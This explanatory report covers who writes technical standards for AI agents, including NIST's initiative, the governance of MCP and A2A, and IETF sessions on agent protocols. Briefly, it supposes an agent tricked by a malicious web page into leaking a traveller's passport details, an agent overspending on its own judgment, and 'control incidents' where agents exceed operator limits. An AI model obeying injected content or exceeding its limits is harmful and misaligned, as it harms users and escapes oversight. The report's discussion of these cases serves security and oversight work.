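# Who writes safety standards for AI agents, and why organized blocs dominate

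## What are standards for AI agents, and where are they written?

Standards for AI agents are technical documents on how these programs find one another, connect to tools, prove who they are and stay under human control. Here, a standard is any agreed technical document that many organizations follow, whether a formal body adopted it or it spread through use. A protocol specifies how systems exchange messages. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) notes that the boundary between protocols and standards is blurred in practice, since a protocol can become a standard through developer adoption alone.

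Volunteers, many of them employed by companies, write most of these documents in committees and online projects. An organization can use the documents without sending anyone to help write them, which economists call free riding. This arrangement raises the questions of whether organized groups steer the outcome and whether safety work gets its share of the effort.

An AI agent is a system that takes in information and acts on its own towards a goal someone has given it. This is roughly the definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a joint document from the US standards agency, NIST, and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA. An agent usually consists of a generative model and "scaffolding", the surrounding software that lets the model use tools.

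### Booking a trip

If a traveller asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel in Lisbon for under 900 euros, the agent has to find out which airlines and hotels deal with agents and what each can do, then query them. Without a common format, the agent's developer would need a separate connection for every airline. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, gives agents one format for calling outside tools and data. Google's Agent2Agent (A2A) covers exchanges between agents, such as the traveller's and the hotel's. OpenAI has a protocol for purchases, and its representative at a February 2026 panel gave family holidays as an example, according to Digital Watch's *U.S. AI Standards Shaping the Future of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2026). All this is interoperability work, which is standards work that lets products from different makers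 operate together.

The hotel also needs to know that the agent is acting for this traveller. This is a matter for security standards, which aim to protect systems from attackers. The easiest method is for the traveller to give the agent a password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes this as a common but bad habit, because nobody can tell afterwards whether the person or the agent acted. It is better to give the agent its own identifier and a short-lived credential that covers only the task and links the agent to the traveller. Companies can already do much of this for their own agents with standards such as OAuth 2.0, a protocol for delegating access. Consumer cases are harder because the hotel has little or no control over the identity of an agent that a stranger brings.

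Other steps call for safety and oversight work, which covers limiting, monitoring, stopping and auditing an agent, and assigning responsibility for what it does. This work has to settle which purchases need the traveller's approval, whether she can halt the agent after it has bought the flight but before it has booked the hotel, what record remains, and who pays if the dates are wrong. IETF's *Agentic AI communications* (2026) works through a restaurant booking and similarly concludes that the diner should confirm any payment and be able to cancel the whole task. Asking for approval more often would not guarantee proper oversight. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving, and concedes that standards for this problem may not exist.

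Security and safety overlap, but an agent can fail at one without failing at the other. It is a security failure if a malicious web page tricks the agent into sending the traveller's passport details to a thief. If nobody tampers with the agent and it still spends 2,000 euros because that was the surest way to get a room, that is a safety failure. NIST, NSA and CISA make nearly the same distinction with the term "control incident", which covers significant actions that break the operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take.

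### The main venues

No single body covers all the standards for AI agents. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, lists eight organizations working on different parts of AI standards, besides various industry groups, and sees less direct duplication between the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) than one might expect. The IETF maintains most of the internet's core protocols. In slides for a July 2026 IETF session, organizers who wanted an IETF group on agent communication left discovery, identity and authorization to three other IETF efforts, and MCP and A2A to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. According to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*, the IETF had held a session earlier that year just to list and coordinate the various efforts. This division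 of labour suits engineers with one well-defined problem, but it is less convenient for someone who wants a rule on when an agent must stop, because such a rule may involve discovery, identity, authorization and messaging at once.

Among the older formal bodies, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, has begun standards specifically on agents, Bucknall and colleagues report, while the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has AI standards that are relevant to agents but not specifically about them. The W3C Semantic Agent Communication Community Group has a draft charter that covers identity, delegation and logs.

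| Venue | Who may join | Who decides | Work on agents, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IETF | Any individual; there is no membership | Chairs judge rough consensus; a steering group gives final approval | A group on discovery, announced as formed; a proposed group on agent communication; existing groups on identity and authorization |
| W3C | Organizations that pay fees, and invited experts; anyone may join a community group | Consensus in the working group, then review by member organizations | A community group on agent communication, which cannot issue W3C standards |
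| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission | National standards bodies, which send experts | National bodies, one vote each | General AI standards that also bear on agents |
| ITU | Governments; companies and universities as sector members or associates | Consensus in study groups; governments have the last word on texts with regulatory implications | Early standards specifically on agents |
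| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the European AI committee | European national standards bodies, which send experts | National bodies, in a weighted vote | Standards for the EU's AI Act, on AI systems in general |
| Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), part of the Linux Foundation | Organizations, in membership tiers; anyone may contribute to a project | Maintainers decide a project's text; a board of member representatives controls the budget | MCP, A2A and four other projects |
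| NIST | Nobody joins; anyone may comment | Agency staff | The AI Agent Standards Initiative; guidance on identity, attacks and incidents |

### From first draft to adoption

At the IETF, a proposal starts as an Internet-Draft, which anyone may post. A draft expires after six months unless someone updates it, and it has no official standing until a working group adopts it. A working group is the committee that drafts a standard, within the limits of its charter. If no existing group fits, supporters can ask for a "birds of a feather" (BoF) session, where the IETF discusses whether to start one.

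The July session on agent communication was a BoF of this kind. The document history in Krishnan's *Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) lists a request on 17 May 2026, two revisions, approval on 11 June and session materials in early July. These steps led only to a discussion of whether a group should exist. According to IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, the chairs told the room that it was not there to design protocols. The IETF director responsible for a parallel group on discovery outlined a tentative timetable, with leadership review in October and a start in November if participants settled matters by September. IETF's *WG Action* notice announces that this group has been formed, although the status line still reads "Proposed WG".

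Once a group exists, participants argue over the text on a mailing list and in meetings. The chairs decide without a vote when there is rough consensus, sometimes after asking the room to hum for or against, and they must make sure that objections have been answered. The Internet Engineering Steering Group then gives final approval. A committee of ten randomly selected contributors appoints the steering group's members, a safeguard that Bucknall and colleagues count among the IETF's most distinctive features. Everyone formally takes part as an individual, but companies employ people to do it full-time.

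ISO works through national standards bodies. One of these bodies or a committee proposes a new project, the members vote on whether to take it up, and experts nominated by the national bodies write the drafts. A draft passes the decisive ballot if two thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions do not count. If thirty participating members vote and nobody else does, eight votes against are therefore enough to stop a draft.

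The European bodies CEN and CENELEC also have their national members vote on standards, but give larger countries more weight in the final vote. Members must then adopt each approved standard nationally and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it. Under both systems, a company that wants a clause changed has to persuade one or more national delegations, and a company with offices in many countries can try in each of them.

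A company usually writes a protocol, releases the code and wins users before donating it to a foundation. Anthropic donated MCP this way in December 2025. Later changes begin as public proposals, which the project's maintainers accept or reject. Member companies hold seats on the foundation's board; at the AAIF, each of the eight top-tier members appoints one representative. The board oversees the budget and reviews proposals to take in new projects, so a seat does not by itself let a company rewrite a protocol.

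These procedures favour different skills, and they competed directly over networking standards in the 1980s. ISO and the CCITT, now the ITU's standardization sector, developed a full set of standards called Open Systems Interconnection through national delegations, before working implementations existed. Governments and large manufacturers backed it. Its rival TCP/IP, which became the internet's foundation, grew through testing and use, and by the early 1990s many of the ISO committees were coordinating their work by email that ran over it. Bucknall and colleagues attribute the outcome partly to the complexity that came from reconciling so many interests within ISO, and partly to the lead that TCP/IP already had among universities.

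### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

All of these documents are voluntary when they are published. The most common pressure to follow them comes from wide adoption. A protocol becomes more useful with each new user, and after a certain point a developer who ignores it loses access to everyone else's tools. MCP reached that point quickly. OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, adopted it in March 2025, and by February 2026 one count cited by Bucknall and colleagues had found more than 70,000 potential MCP servers, the small programs that offer tools to agents. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of hosts. Whoever controls such a protocol's specification has considerable power over other companies, even without legal authority.

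People tend to adopt standards for features they want immediately, and security is often not one of them. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's basic protocol, became a standard in 2000. Card companies required it for payments, but in 2017 half of the most popular websites still did not use it by default. Bucknall and colleagues attribute its eventual widespread use to cheap and simple certificates, browser warnings, and a US order that federal websites support it by the end of 2016.

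The federal order shows how a large buyer or operator can make an optional document a condition of doing business. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects something similar for agents and advises financial institutions to engage with NIST before its voluntary standards begin to influence procurement requirements and supervision.

Law can do the same more directly. In the European Union, a harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law. A company may comply in some other way, but it then has to show that its method suffices, so many firms will prefer the standard.

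American officials tend to stress the voluntary side. At the February panel, according to Digital Watch, the acting director of NIST's AI centre said that brake lights are red because industry agreed on the colour, not because government imposed it. US federal safety rules do require red brake lights, but those rules drew on standards that the automotive engineers' own society had written. Much of an industry agreement therefore became law, which is one reason it matters who took part when engineers wrote the first version.

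### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, can convene companies, publish guidance and fund research, but it cannot compel companies to follow its guidance. On 17 February 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched an initiative on agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists the aims as confident adoption, secure operation and interoperability, along with "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

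The initiative has three pillars, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) sets out in more detail:

- Industry-led standards. NIST hosts technical meetings, looks for gaps and publishes voluntary guidelines, and it works to keep the United States in a leading position in international standards bodies.
- Community-led protocols. NIST tries to remove barriers to interoperable protocols, while the National Science Foundation funds the development and security of open-source projects.
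- Research. NIST studies how agents can prove their identity, and it develops security evaluations that protocol designers and consumers can use.

Security and identity appear by name in this plan. Human oversight does not have a pillar, though it can enter through guidelines or research.

NIST began by asking for opinions. It requested comments on agent security by 9 March and planned listening sessions from April on what holds back adoption in particular sectors. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked how organizations might identify agents, how agents differ from other software and what support MCP was getting. The August blog post drew on the replies, and a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October.

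In NIST's later documents, an "SI agent" is an ordinary AI agent. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI). The October guidance from NIST and the two security agencies offers ten voluntary practices for preventing, detecting, stopping and reporting incidents in which agents exceed their limits. Of everything NIST has published since February, this guidance comes closest to safety and oversight work. However, its main audience is organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and the agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to those who deploy such agents.

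In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people. The report's list of future tasks includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agent systems, open for comment until 18 December, to give other standards writers a common vocabulary. These publications are guidance or drafts, not protocols that a traveller's agent could run.

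### Measuring concentration

The simplest way to measure whether a few people or companies dominate a committee is to calculate the top contributors' share of the work. At the IETF, the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of drafts from 2010 to 2019, according to an analysis that Bucknall and colleagues cite. If all contributors had written the same amount, that tenth would have written 10%.

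The Gini coefficient takes in the whole distribution. It runs from 0, when all contribute equally, towards 1, when one contributor does nearly everything. Suppose four authors write 14, 3, 2 and 1 drafts, 20 in all. The top author's share is 70%. For the Gini coefficient, take the gap between every pair of authors (11, 12, 13, 1, 2 and 1), add the gaps up and divide by the number of authors times the number of drafts:

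Gini = 40 ÷ (4 × 20) = 0.5

If each author had written five drafts, every gap would be zero, and so would the coefficient. If one author had written all 20, the coefficient would be 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. That is the highest value possible with four people, and the maximum approaches 1 as the group grows.

Both measures depend on who is counted. Including four more people who joined the mailing list but wrote nothing raises the Gini coefficient from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the drafts are the same. A figure for authors therefore can't be compared with a figure for all participants.

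Both numbers measure participation, meaning being present or writing text, rather than influence, meaning changing what a body finally adopts. They also cannot identify a bloc, which is several organizations or employees that coordinate their drafts, positions or votes. For example, four authors with five drafts each have a Gini coefficient of zero even if all four work for the same company. Counting by employer would show that company's share, but proving coordination would still require evidence of what the four did together.

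## Who decides what goes into MCP and A2A?

Two employees of Anthropic make the final decisions on the text of MCP, and eight companies with one vote each decide on A2A. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) hosts both protocols and controls the budget and the admission of new projects. Bucknall and colleagues examined the rules behind this arrangement in October 2026 and concluded that many design choices, which might each look minor, together give authority to a few technology companies and their staff.

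### What the two protocols do

MCP connects an agent to tools, and A2A connects agents to each other. Under A2A, each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its abilities and address, and other agents use the card to decide where to send a task.

*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant that urgently needs an ingredient. The restaurant's agent uses A2A to get prices and delivery times from suppliers' agents, and MCP to read its own inventory system. Two more protocols cover the checkout and the payment.

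The omissions in these documents also matter for oversight. MCP's specification states that users must consent to all data access and operations, but Bucknall and colleagues note that it leaves responsibility for this with users and the developers who build on it. In the Lisbon example, the traveller's application therefore determines whether she gets a clear chance to refuse a purchase.

### How they came to the foundation

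Each protocol started inside a single company. Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation on 23 June, with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow as founding members, according to Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). IBM merged its competing protocol into A2A that August. The first stable version of A2A, released in March 2026, added signed agent cards, which let an agent check cryptographically who issued a card.

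MCP stayed with Anthropic for longer. The Linux Foundation (2025) launched the AAIF on 9 December 2025 with three donated projects: MCP, OpenAI's AGENTS.md format for giving instructions to coding agents, and goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block.

A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) on 17 August 2026. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) argues that A2A's more than 150 partner organizations include direct competitors, who will work together only if no single participant is in control. By then the AAIF had 247 members, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). It now lists ten projects, four more than in October.

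### Who controls MCP's text

Anyone may propose a change to MCP. A group of core maintainers meets every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, can veto any decision and can appoint and remove core maintainers. MCP's governance page calls their role "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a nickname used in open-source projects.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has no seats reserved for companies. Positions belong to individuals, who keep them if they change employers. A contributor who wants to become a member needs either two sponsors from different organizations or one sponsor who is a core or lead maintainer. The two-organization rule is meant to prevent one organization from capturing the project, but the second option makes it easy to bypass. Bucknall and colleagues found that everyone in MCP's leadership worked for one of the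 eight companies in the AAIF's top membership tier.

The same rules call the lead maintainer's role "a lifetime appointment reserved for project founders", but Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-invented MCP, has given it up. In April 2026 Soria Parra announced on the Model Context Protocol blog that Delimarsky, who had worked at Microsoft before Anthropic, was becoming a lead maintainer, and that an AWS engineer was joining the core group. When a lead maintainer leaves, the remaining one picks the successor. Core maintainers can start the succession process only if a lead maintainer is unable to continue, and they cannot dismiss one for poor decisions.

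Only MCP's two lead maintainers may propose changes to its governance rules, so together they can block any reform. Bucknall and colleagues infer that a decision to make the project more accountable "can only be made by two people". This is slightly too strong, because an amendment also needs approval from two thirds of the core maintainers and from LF Projects, the legal entity through which the Linux Foundation hosts MCP. The core group has eight members, including the two leads, so an amendment needs six votes. Even if both leads vote in favour, they need the votes of four of the other six members. However, the leads can also remove core maintainers, which weakens this check.

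The project considered more open procedures but rejected them. *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* (Soria Parra, 2025) rejects electing new leaders because an election could be disruptive and slow at a critical time. It also rejects letting every maintainer propose amendments, because that might make the rules unstable. It sets a minimum comment period of five days instead of 30. That suits people who attend the fortnightly meetings, but a university or charity that follows the project from a distance could easily miss the comment period.

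### Who controls A2A's text

According to a March 2026 copy of the Agent2Agent (A2A) governance file, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM each appoint one employee to a technical steering committee and can replace that person at will. The committee aims for consensus and votes when it has to. Half of the members make a quorum, and most decisions at a meeting need a majority of those present, so three companies can settle a matter if only four members attend. An electronic vote held without a meeting needs five of the eight.

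Anyone may contribute to A2A, but the committee decides who becomes a maintainer and can change the project's files. Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *Revisiting Sustainability by Design in AI Protocol Governance* that a small core accounts for most of the interactions in the project's public records.

A2A's governance file treats the committee's eight company seats as an initial arrangement. The companies that now hold those seats must choose a permanent one, by election or some other method. The change is due 18 months after the project began, which is late December 2026 counting from the June 2025 launch, unless the committee sets a different date. MCP has no comparable date for reconsidering its leadership.

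### What the foundation's members get

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) sells membership in tiers. According to its current price list, the platinum tier is limited to eight members and is unavailable. The eight are AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the same companies as at the launch. Of these, only AWS, Google and Microsoft also have seats on A2A's steering committee.

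A platinum member pays $350,000 in dues, or $370,000 if it does not already belong to the Linux Foundation, and gets a guaranteed seat on the governing board. Gold members pay at least $200,000 each and together elect one representative. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $95,000, depending on their size and Linux Foundation membership, and have no board seat. Approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies can join free as associates, without a vote or a seat. An organization that works on AI safety would usually join as an associate. It can take part in technical discussions and suggest new working groups, but it has no say over the budget.

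The technical committee, which reviews proposals for new projects, is narrower still, with one representative from each platinum member and none from the other tiers. The Agentic AI Foundation's July 2026 list of committee members matches this, with a chair from Anthropic and a co-chair from Microsoft. The board's chair works for AWS. The foundation also set up seven working groups on subjects such as security, identity and regulation. Platinum members chaired all seven, although gold and silver members are also eligible.

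Bucknall and colleagues also found that the AAIF's charter gives a veto to each platinum member that has contributed a project. During a three-year startup period, any of these members can block amendments to the charter, new rules or policies, additional projects and any increase in the platinum limit. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the members with this veto. They don't list Google, even though A2A is now an AAIF project, perhaps because Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation before the AAIF existed. If the three years began with the foundation's launch, the veto will end in December 2028.

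These rules show who has votes, but not that the eight companies vote as a bloc, and several of them compete directly. The closest thing to evidence of coordination is that some people hold posts in both MCP and the AAIF. One of MCP's lead maintainers chairs the AAIF's technical committee, a core maintainer is the committee's co-chair, and another core maintainer sits on both the committee and the board. They can easily align the protocol with the foundation, but their holding several posts does not prove that their employers coordinate.

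Bucknall and colleagues worry that the rules would let lead maintainers steer MCP towards their employer's models, block functions that would help a competitor, or decline a security measure that does not suit their employer. The researchers say explicitly that they do not allege any abuse, but they found no AAIF policy on conflicts of interest.

### How other bodies fill their seats

The Linux Foundation also hosts the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) and the PyTorch Foundation. The CNCF's projects include Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and the PyTorch Foundation is named after a widely used toolkit for building AI models. Both foundations sell membership in tiers, as the AAIF does, but Bucknall and colleagues show that both distribute seats more widely than the AAIF.

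| | AAIF | CNCF | PyTorch Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on platinum members | Eight | None | None |
| Board seats for platinum members | One each | One each | One each |
| Board seats for gold members | One in total | One per five members, up to three | One per three members |
| Board seats for silver members | None | One per ten members, up to three | One per ten members, up to three |
| Other board seats | None | Chairs of the technical committee and the end-user board; two elected developers | One for associate members; one for the technical council |
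| Technical body | One representative per platinum member | Eleven members: the board elects six, end users two, project maintainers one and the committee itself two | One representative per platinum member, one per three gold members and one per qualifying project |

If a foundation had eight platinum, 15 gold and 30 silver members, the platinum members would hold eight of the nine board seats under the AAIF's rules. Under the CNCF's rules they would hold eight of 18, with three seats for gold members, three for silver and four for others. Under PyTorch's rules they would also hold eight of 18, with five seats for gold members, three for silver and two for others. Platinum members would therefore need at least two more votes for a majority at the CNCF or PyTorch. Their share could be higher in practice, because neither foundation limits how many companies may buy a platinum seat.

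A broader board can still meet in private. Under the PyTorch Foundation's charter, board meetings are private unless a majority decides otherwise, while the AAIF's technical committee records its meetings and lets anyone watch.

The IETF does not sell any of its senior posts. Its nominating committee, ten people drawn at random from a pool of volunteers, appoints the steering group. It also appoints people to the Internet Architecture Board, which sets long-term technical direction, and to the board of the company that runs the IETF's administration. Volunteers must qualify for the draw, for example by having attended three of the last five meetings. A company whose employees made up a fifth of the pool could expect two of the ten places. It could not get more, because the rules allow at most two members with the same main affiliation.

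The IETF can also remove its leaders, most of whom serve two-year terms. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition, a recall committee is chosen by the same random method and can dismiss a leader by a three-quarters majority.

These rules limit how much any one employer controls appointments, but they do not make the IETF representative of the people who use the internet. Bucknall and colleagues also report allegations that companies have captured the IETF by paying employees to take part "as individuals", and criticism that its confrontational working style keeps nonprofits out. They present the IETF as a source of ideas for the AAIF rather than a model to copy in full.

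### What different rules would change

End-user seats would represent companies that run agents but do not sell the underlying technology. The CNCF has a separate advisory board for such companies, and they choose two of the 11 members of its technical committee. Candidates at the AAIF could include Visa and Wells Fargo, which joined as gold members in August 2026 and share one board seat with all the other gold members. A bank has to answer to customers and regulators when an agent makes a wrong payment, so it may care more than a toolmaker about approvals and records. But these seats would still go to companies, such as a hotel chain, and not to the travellers whose money the agents spend.

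Elections would let contributors replace leaders who had lost their confidence. Active contributors to Kubernetes elect its seven-member steering committee for two-year terms. If MCP did the same, Anthropic's employees would have to keep the support of people at other companies. But companies that pay many engineers to contribute would still have the most voters, and someone who studies the effects of agents without contributing to the project would have no vote. A limit on seats per employer, like the IETF's, would address only the first problem.

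Letting core maintainers recall the lead maintainers would be a smaller change. PyTorch also has a lead maintainer in the "benevolent dictator" style, but a supermajority of its core maintainers can remove the lead. The same rule would not work well at MCP unless the lead maintainers lost their power to dismiss core maintainers, because they could otherwise dismiss their critics before a vote. The IETF avoids this problem by having a randomly drawn group decide on recalls.

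The AAIF's board and MCP's maintainers would also need separate reforms. New board seats would affect the budget and the choice of projects, but not the lead maintainers' veto over MCP's text. Each reform needs the consent of people who would lose power by it. The lead maintainers would have to propose a change at MCP, and until the startup period ends, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI could each block a change to the AAIF's charter.

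### The case for concentrated control

A small group can decide quickly and keep a design coherent. Coherence is MCP's stated reason for limiting the number of core maintainers. The argument has some force while a protocol is changing every few months, and the complexity of Open Systems Interconnection also suggests that broad representation has drawbacks. Supporters can also argue that MCP will share power more widely once its growth slows. Bucknall and colleagues reply that they found no time limit on any of the arrangements except the AAIF's startup period.

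Bucknall and colleagues take the argument about security more seriously, and accept that concentrated power may be helpful or even necessary for putting protections into a protocol early. Internet security protocols spread slowly even after the technology was ready, and a leader with enough authority might avoid some of that delay.

MCP's record is mixed. In March 2025 the project added an optional way for servers to control access, which relied on agent software automatically registering itself with each server. Many server developers lacked the expertise to build this correctly. In one study that Bucknall and colleagues cite, 96.6% of the tested servers with access control had a flaw in the registration step. The project moved to a different method in November 2025, and eight months is fast for a standard. It kept the old method as a fallback so existing software would still work.

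In the second case, Anthropic turned down a security measure. In April 2026, OX Security reported that MCP's official development kits pass a start-up command from a configuration file straight to the computer's operating system without checking it. An attacker who can change the file can therefore run other programs. Anthropic answered that this was not a vulnerability in MCP, because the design assumes that the configuration file is trustworthy, and that application developers should protect the file. One proposed remedy, launching only verified servers, would have broken the way every existing server of this type starts, so there was a real engineering reason to refuse it. Still, the case shows that leaders who can impose a security measure can also turn one down, and outsiders who disagree cannot replace them.

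Dissatisfied contributors can copy MCP's code and specification and develop a separate version, known as a fork, because both carry the Apache 2.0 licence. Bucknall and colleagues doubt that a fork could compete, because MCP already has so many users and many of the companies that might back an alternative support MCP through the AAIF. A threat to fork is probably credible from a company such as Google or OpenAI, which could take many users with it, and this may restrain Anthropic's maintainers when they deal with other large companies. The right to fork gives a small developer or a nonprofit much less influence.

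The right to fork is also useful only to people who build software. MCP's stewards say it is becoming critical infrastructure for AI, and Bucknall and colleagues argue that people who never contribute to such a system still have a legitimate interest in how it is run.

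## Who writes the agent proposals at the IETF?

Employees of telecoms companies wrote many of the IETF's proposals on agents, including employees of the equipment makers Huawei, Cisco and Nokia and of the Chinese network operators China Mobile and China Telecom. Writing the proposals has not given these companies control over the outcome. At a session in July 2026, participants supported forming a working group on agent communication by 154 to 51, but rejected the scope the companies had presented by 124 to 38.

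### A sample of agent drafts

There seems to be no published count of agent drafts by employer. A rough substitute is the IETF's *Dynamic Multi-agent Secured Collaboration (dmsc)*, which listed 18 Internet-Drafts in the first half of July 2026. They all relate to DMSC, a proposal for helping many agents work together across networks. Six titles mention "gateways", points in a network where an operator could help agents find and reach each other. If agents came to depend on gateways, operators and equipment makers would have something new to run and sell.

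Counting the files on this list would be misleading, because two of the 18 are probably the same proposal. Both are titled "Gateway Mediation Layer for AI Agent Collaboration", and their latest versions appeared three days apart. No working group had adopted any of the 18. The file names contain surnames such as Li, Liu and Zhang, but a surname is not enough to identify a person, an employer or a country.

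The drafts usually state who employs their authors. *Requirements and Enabling Technologies* (Akhavain, Liu et al., 2025) set out requirements for agent protocols a year before the July sessions. In January 2026, *Dynamic Multi-agents Secured Collaboration Infrastructure architecture* (Li and Wang, 2026) proposed that a network's control and forwarding functions take an active part in agents' collaboration. Its May version (Li, Wang et al., 2026) added authors from two more companies. Zhang and co-authors (2026) wrote a set of DMSC protocols, and Yao and Liu (2026) proposed a more general framework in *AI Agent Interoperable Protocol Framework (AIPF)*.

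| Draft | Date | Employers among the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Akhavain and colleagues | July 2025 | Huawei, China Telecom, China Unicom |
| Li and Wang | January 2026 | China Telecom |
| Zhang | February 2026 | AsiaInfo, Zhongguancun Laboratory |
| Li and colleagues | May 2026 | China Telecom, Huawei, New H3C |
| Yao and Liu | June 2026 | China Mobile, Alibaba Cloud |

All of these employers are based in China, but the sample is tiny and leans towards DMSC. The request that Krishnan edited for the July session on agent communication also cites drafts by Jonathan Rosenberg and Cullen Jennings, who work for the American companies Five9 and Cisco. An employer's home country is also a poor guide to where its people work. Arashmid Akhavain, for example, works for Huawei's Canadian subsidiary.

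Even a complete list of employers would need cleaning up, because one company can appear under several names. In an April 2024 snapshot of the IETF's *Internet-Draft and RFC statistics*, "Cisco Systems" comes first with 161 authors, ahead of "Huawei Technologies" with 98 and "Huawei" with 94. Combining each company's spellings and subsidiaries gives Huawei about 208 authors and Cisco about 170, which puts Huawei first. A few people may be counted twice because they appear under two spellings, but probably not enough to change the order.

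### Three sessions in Vienna

The IETF held three sessions on agents at its July 2026 meeting in Vienna. DAWN, short for Discovery of Agents With Names, was about how agents find each other.

The main disagreement at DAWN was about scale. A company can keep a directory of its own agents, but searching the whole internet for any agent that translates French into English is much harder. According to minutes from the IETF (2026), Eric Rescorla, an independent engineer, said that discovery at internet scale was not plausible. Rosenberg wanted to limit the work to a single domain or organization, and two Huawei employees also asked for a narrower focus. Others worried about leaving people out. Steven Mih, who had tested an implementation the previous weekend, asked the group to provide for the many agents that have no domain name. Éric Vyncke, the responsible IETF director, said at the end that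 he was unsure whether a working group would result.

The IETF approved the DAWN working group's charter on 22 October, in time for the November meeting in San Francisco, as Vyncke had hoped in July. IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) covers discovery on a local network (such as all the agents in a shop), within an organization, and between partners that already trust each other, but not searches of the wider internet. The critics therefore got much of the narrower scope they had asked for.

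DAWN's supporters also competed with engineers who wanted to reuse existing technology. APNIC's *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026) describes a debate in another IETF group over listing an organization's agents in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Supporters of the listing said it could work without a new protocol. DAWN's charter requires the group to consider DNS but not to use it.

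The agentproto session, on agent communication, took place in Vienna on 23 July. At a March meeting in Shenzhen, its supporters announced that they expected to be ready to request a working group in July, according to slides from the IETF (2026). They expected 200 people at the Vienna session, and 368 came. The table combines the names in Krishnan's request, the presenters in the IETF's draft minutes and the employers on the IETF's attendance list, and counts each company's subsidiaries together.

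| Employer | Based in | Proponents | Presenters | Attendees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | China | 3 | 3 | 31 |
| Cisco | United States | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| China Mobile | China | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Nokia | Finland | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Alibaba | China | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Five9 | United States | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| All others | | 0 | 0 | 291 |

Huawei's row leaves out five attendees from Futurewei, its American research arm. Counting the proponents by email address would have missed both Cisco employees, because they gave personal addresses.

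The presenters wanted the working group to write a protocol for long-running sessions between agents, and a framework document on how to combine that protocol with other groups' work on discovery, identity and authorization. The session protocol would sit underneath MCP and A2A and serve both. The presenters gave the example of a business traveller who says "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The cancellation has to reach every agent involved in the hotel booking without disturbing the flight, and they argued that the web's existing protocols do not handle this.

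Participants broadly supported working on agent communication, agreeing by 155 to 30 that there was a clear need for interoperability and by 158 to 30 that the IETF was the right place for the work. The vote of 124 to 38 against the initial scope is harder to interpret because participants wanted different changes. Stephen Farrell of Trinity College Dublin suggested dropping the framework and waiting until someone had shown that agents could pass authorization information safely. Ted Hardie wanted to do the framework first and to describe the whole project as passing context, meaning information about a task, between agents. Others wanted to broaden the scope. Altanai Bisht of Cisco Meraki, for instance, objected to excluding how agents behave. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the presenters, remarked that a scope could be correct without being complete.

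Several people doubted that the developers of MCP and A2A would want the new protocol. Santosh Pallagatti of the security company Zscaler said that both protocols already handle sessions and context at scale, and asked why their communities would rebuild them on an IETF standard. Maxwell Gerber of Twilio noted that the next version of MCP would remove sessions from the protocol. Rosenberg replied that MCP's difficulties with sessions showed the need for a new protocol. Two Anthropic employees and one OpenAI employee attended. Dapeng Liu of Alibaba said that someone from the MCP project had already proposed a change to the draft charter.

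The group may also struggle to find developers. While 137 people said they were willing to write or review drafts, only 42 said they would implement the protocols. The implementation question came last and fewer people answered it, but the gap is still large for an organization that prides itself on working software.

After the session, the IETF planned a new mailing list where participants could revise the charter. DAWN's October charter names agentproto as a working group to coordinate with, which suggests that the IETF's leaders at least expected that group to form. Agent drafts kept arriving. The IETF's *Internet-Drafts submitted during the last 7 days* (2026) lists 145 active drafts on all subjects from the week around 9 November, including one on using the routing protocol LISP with AI agents.

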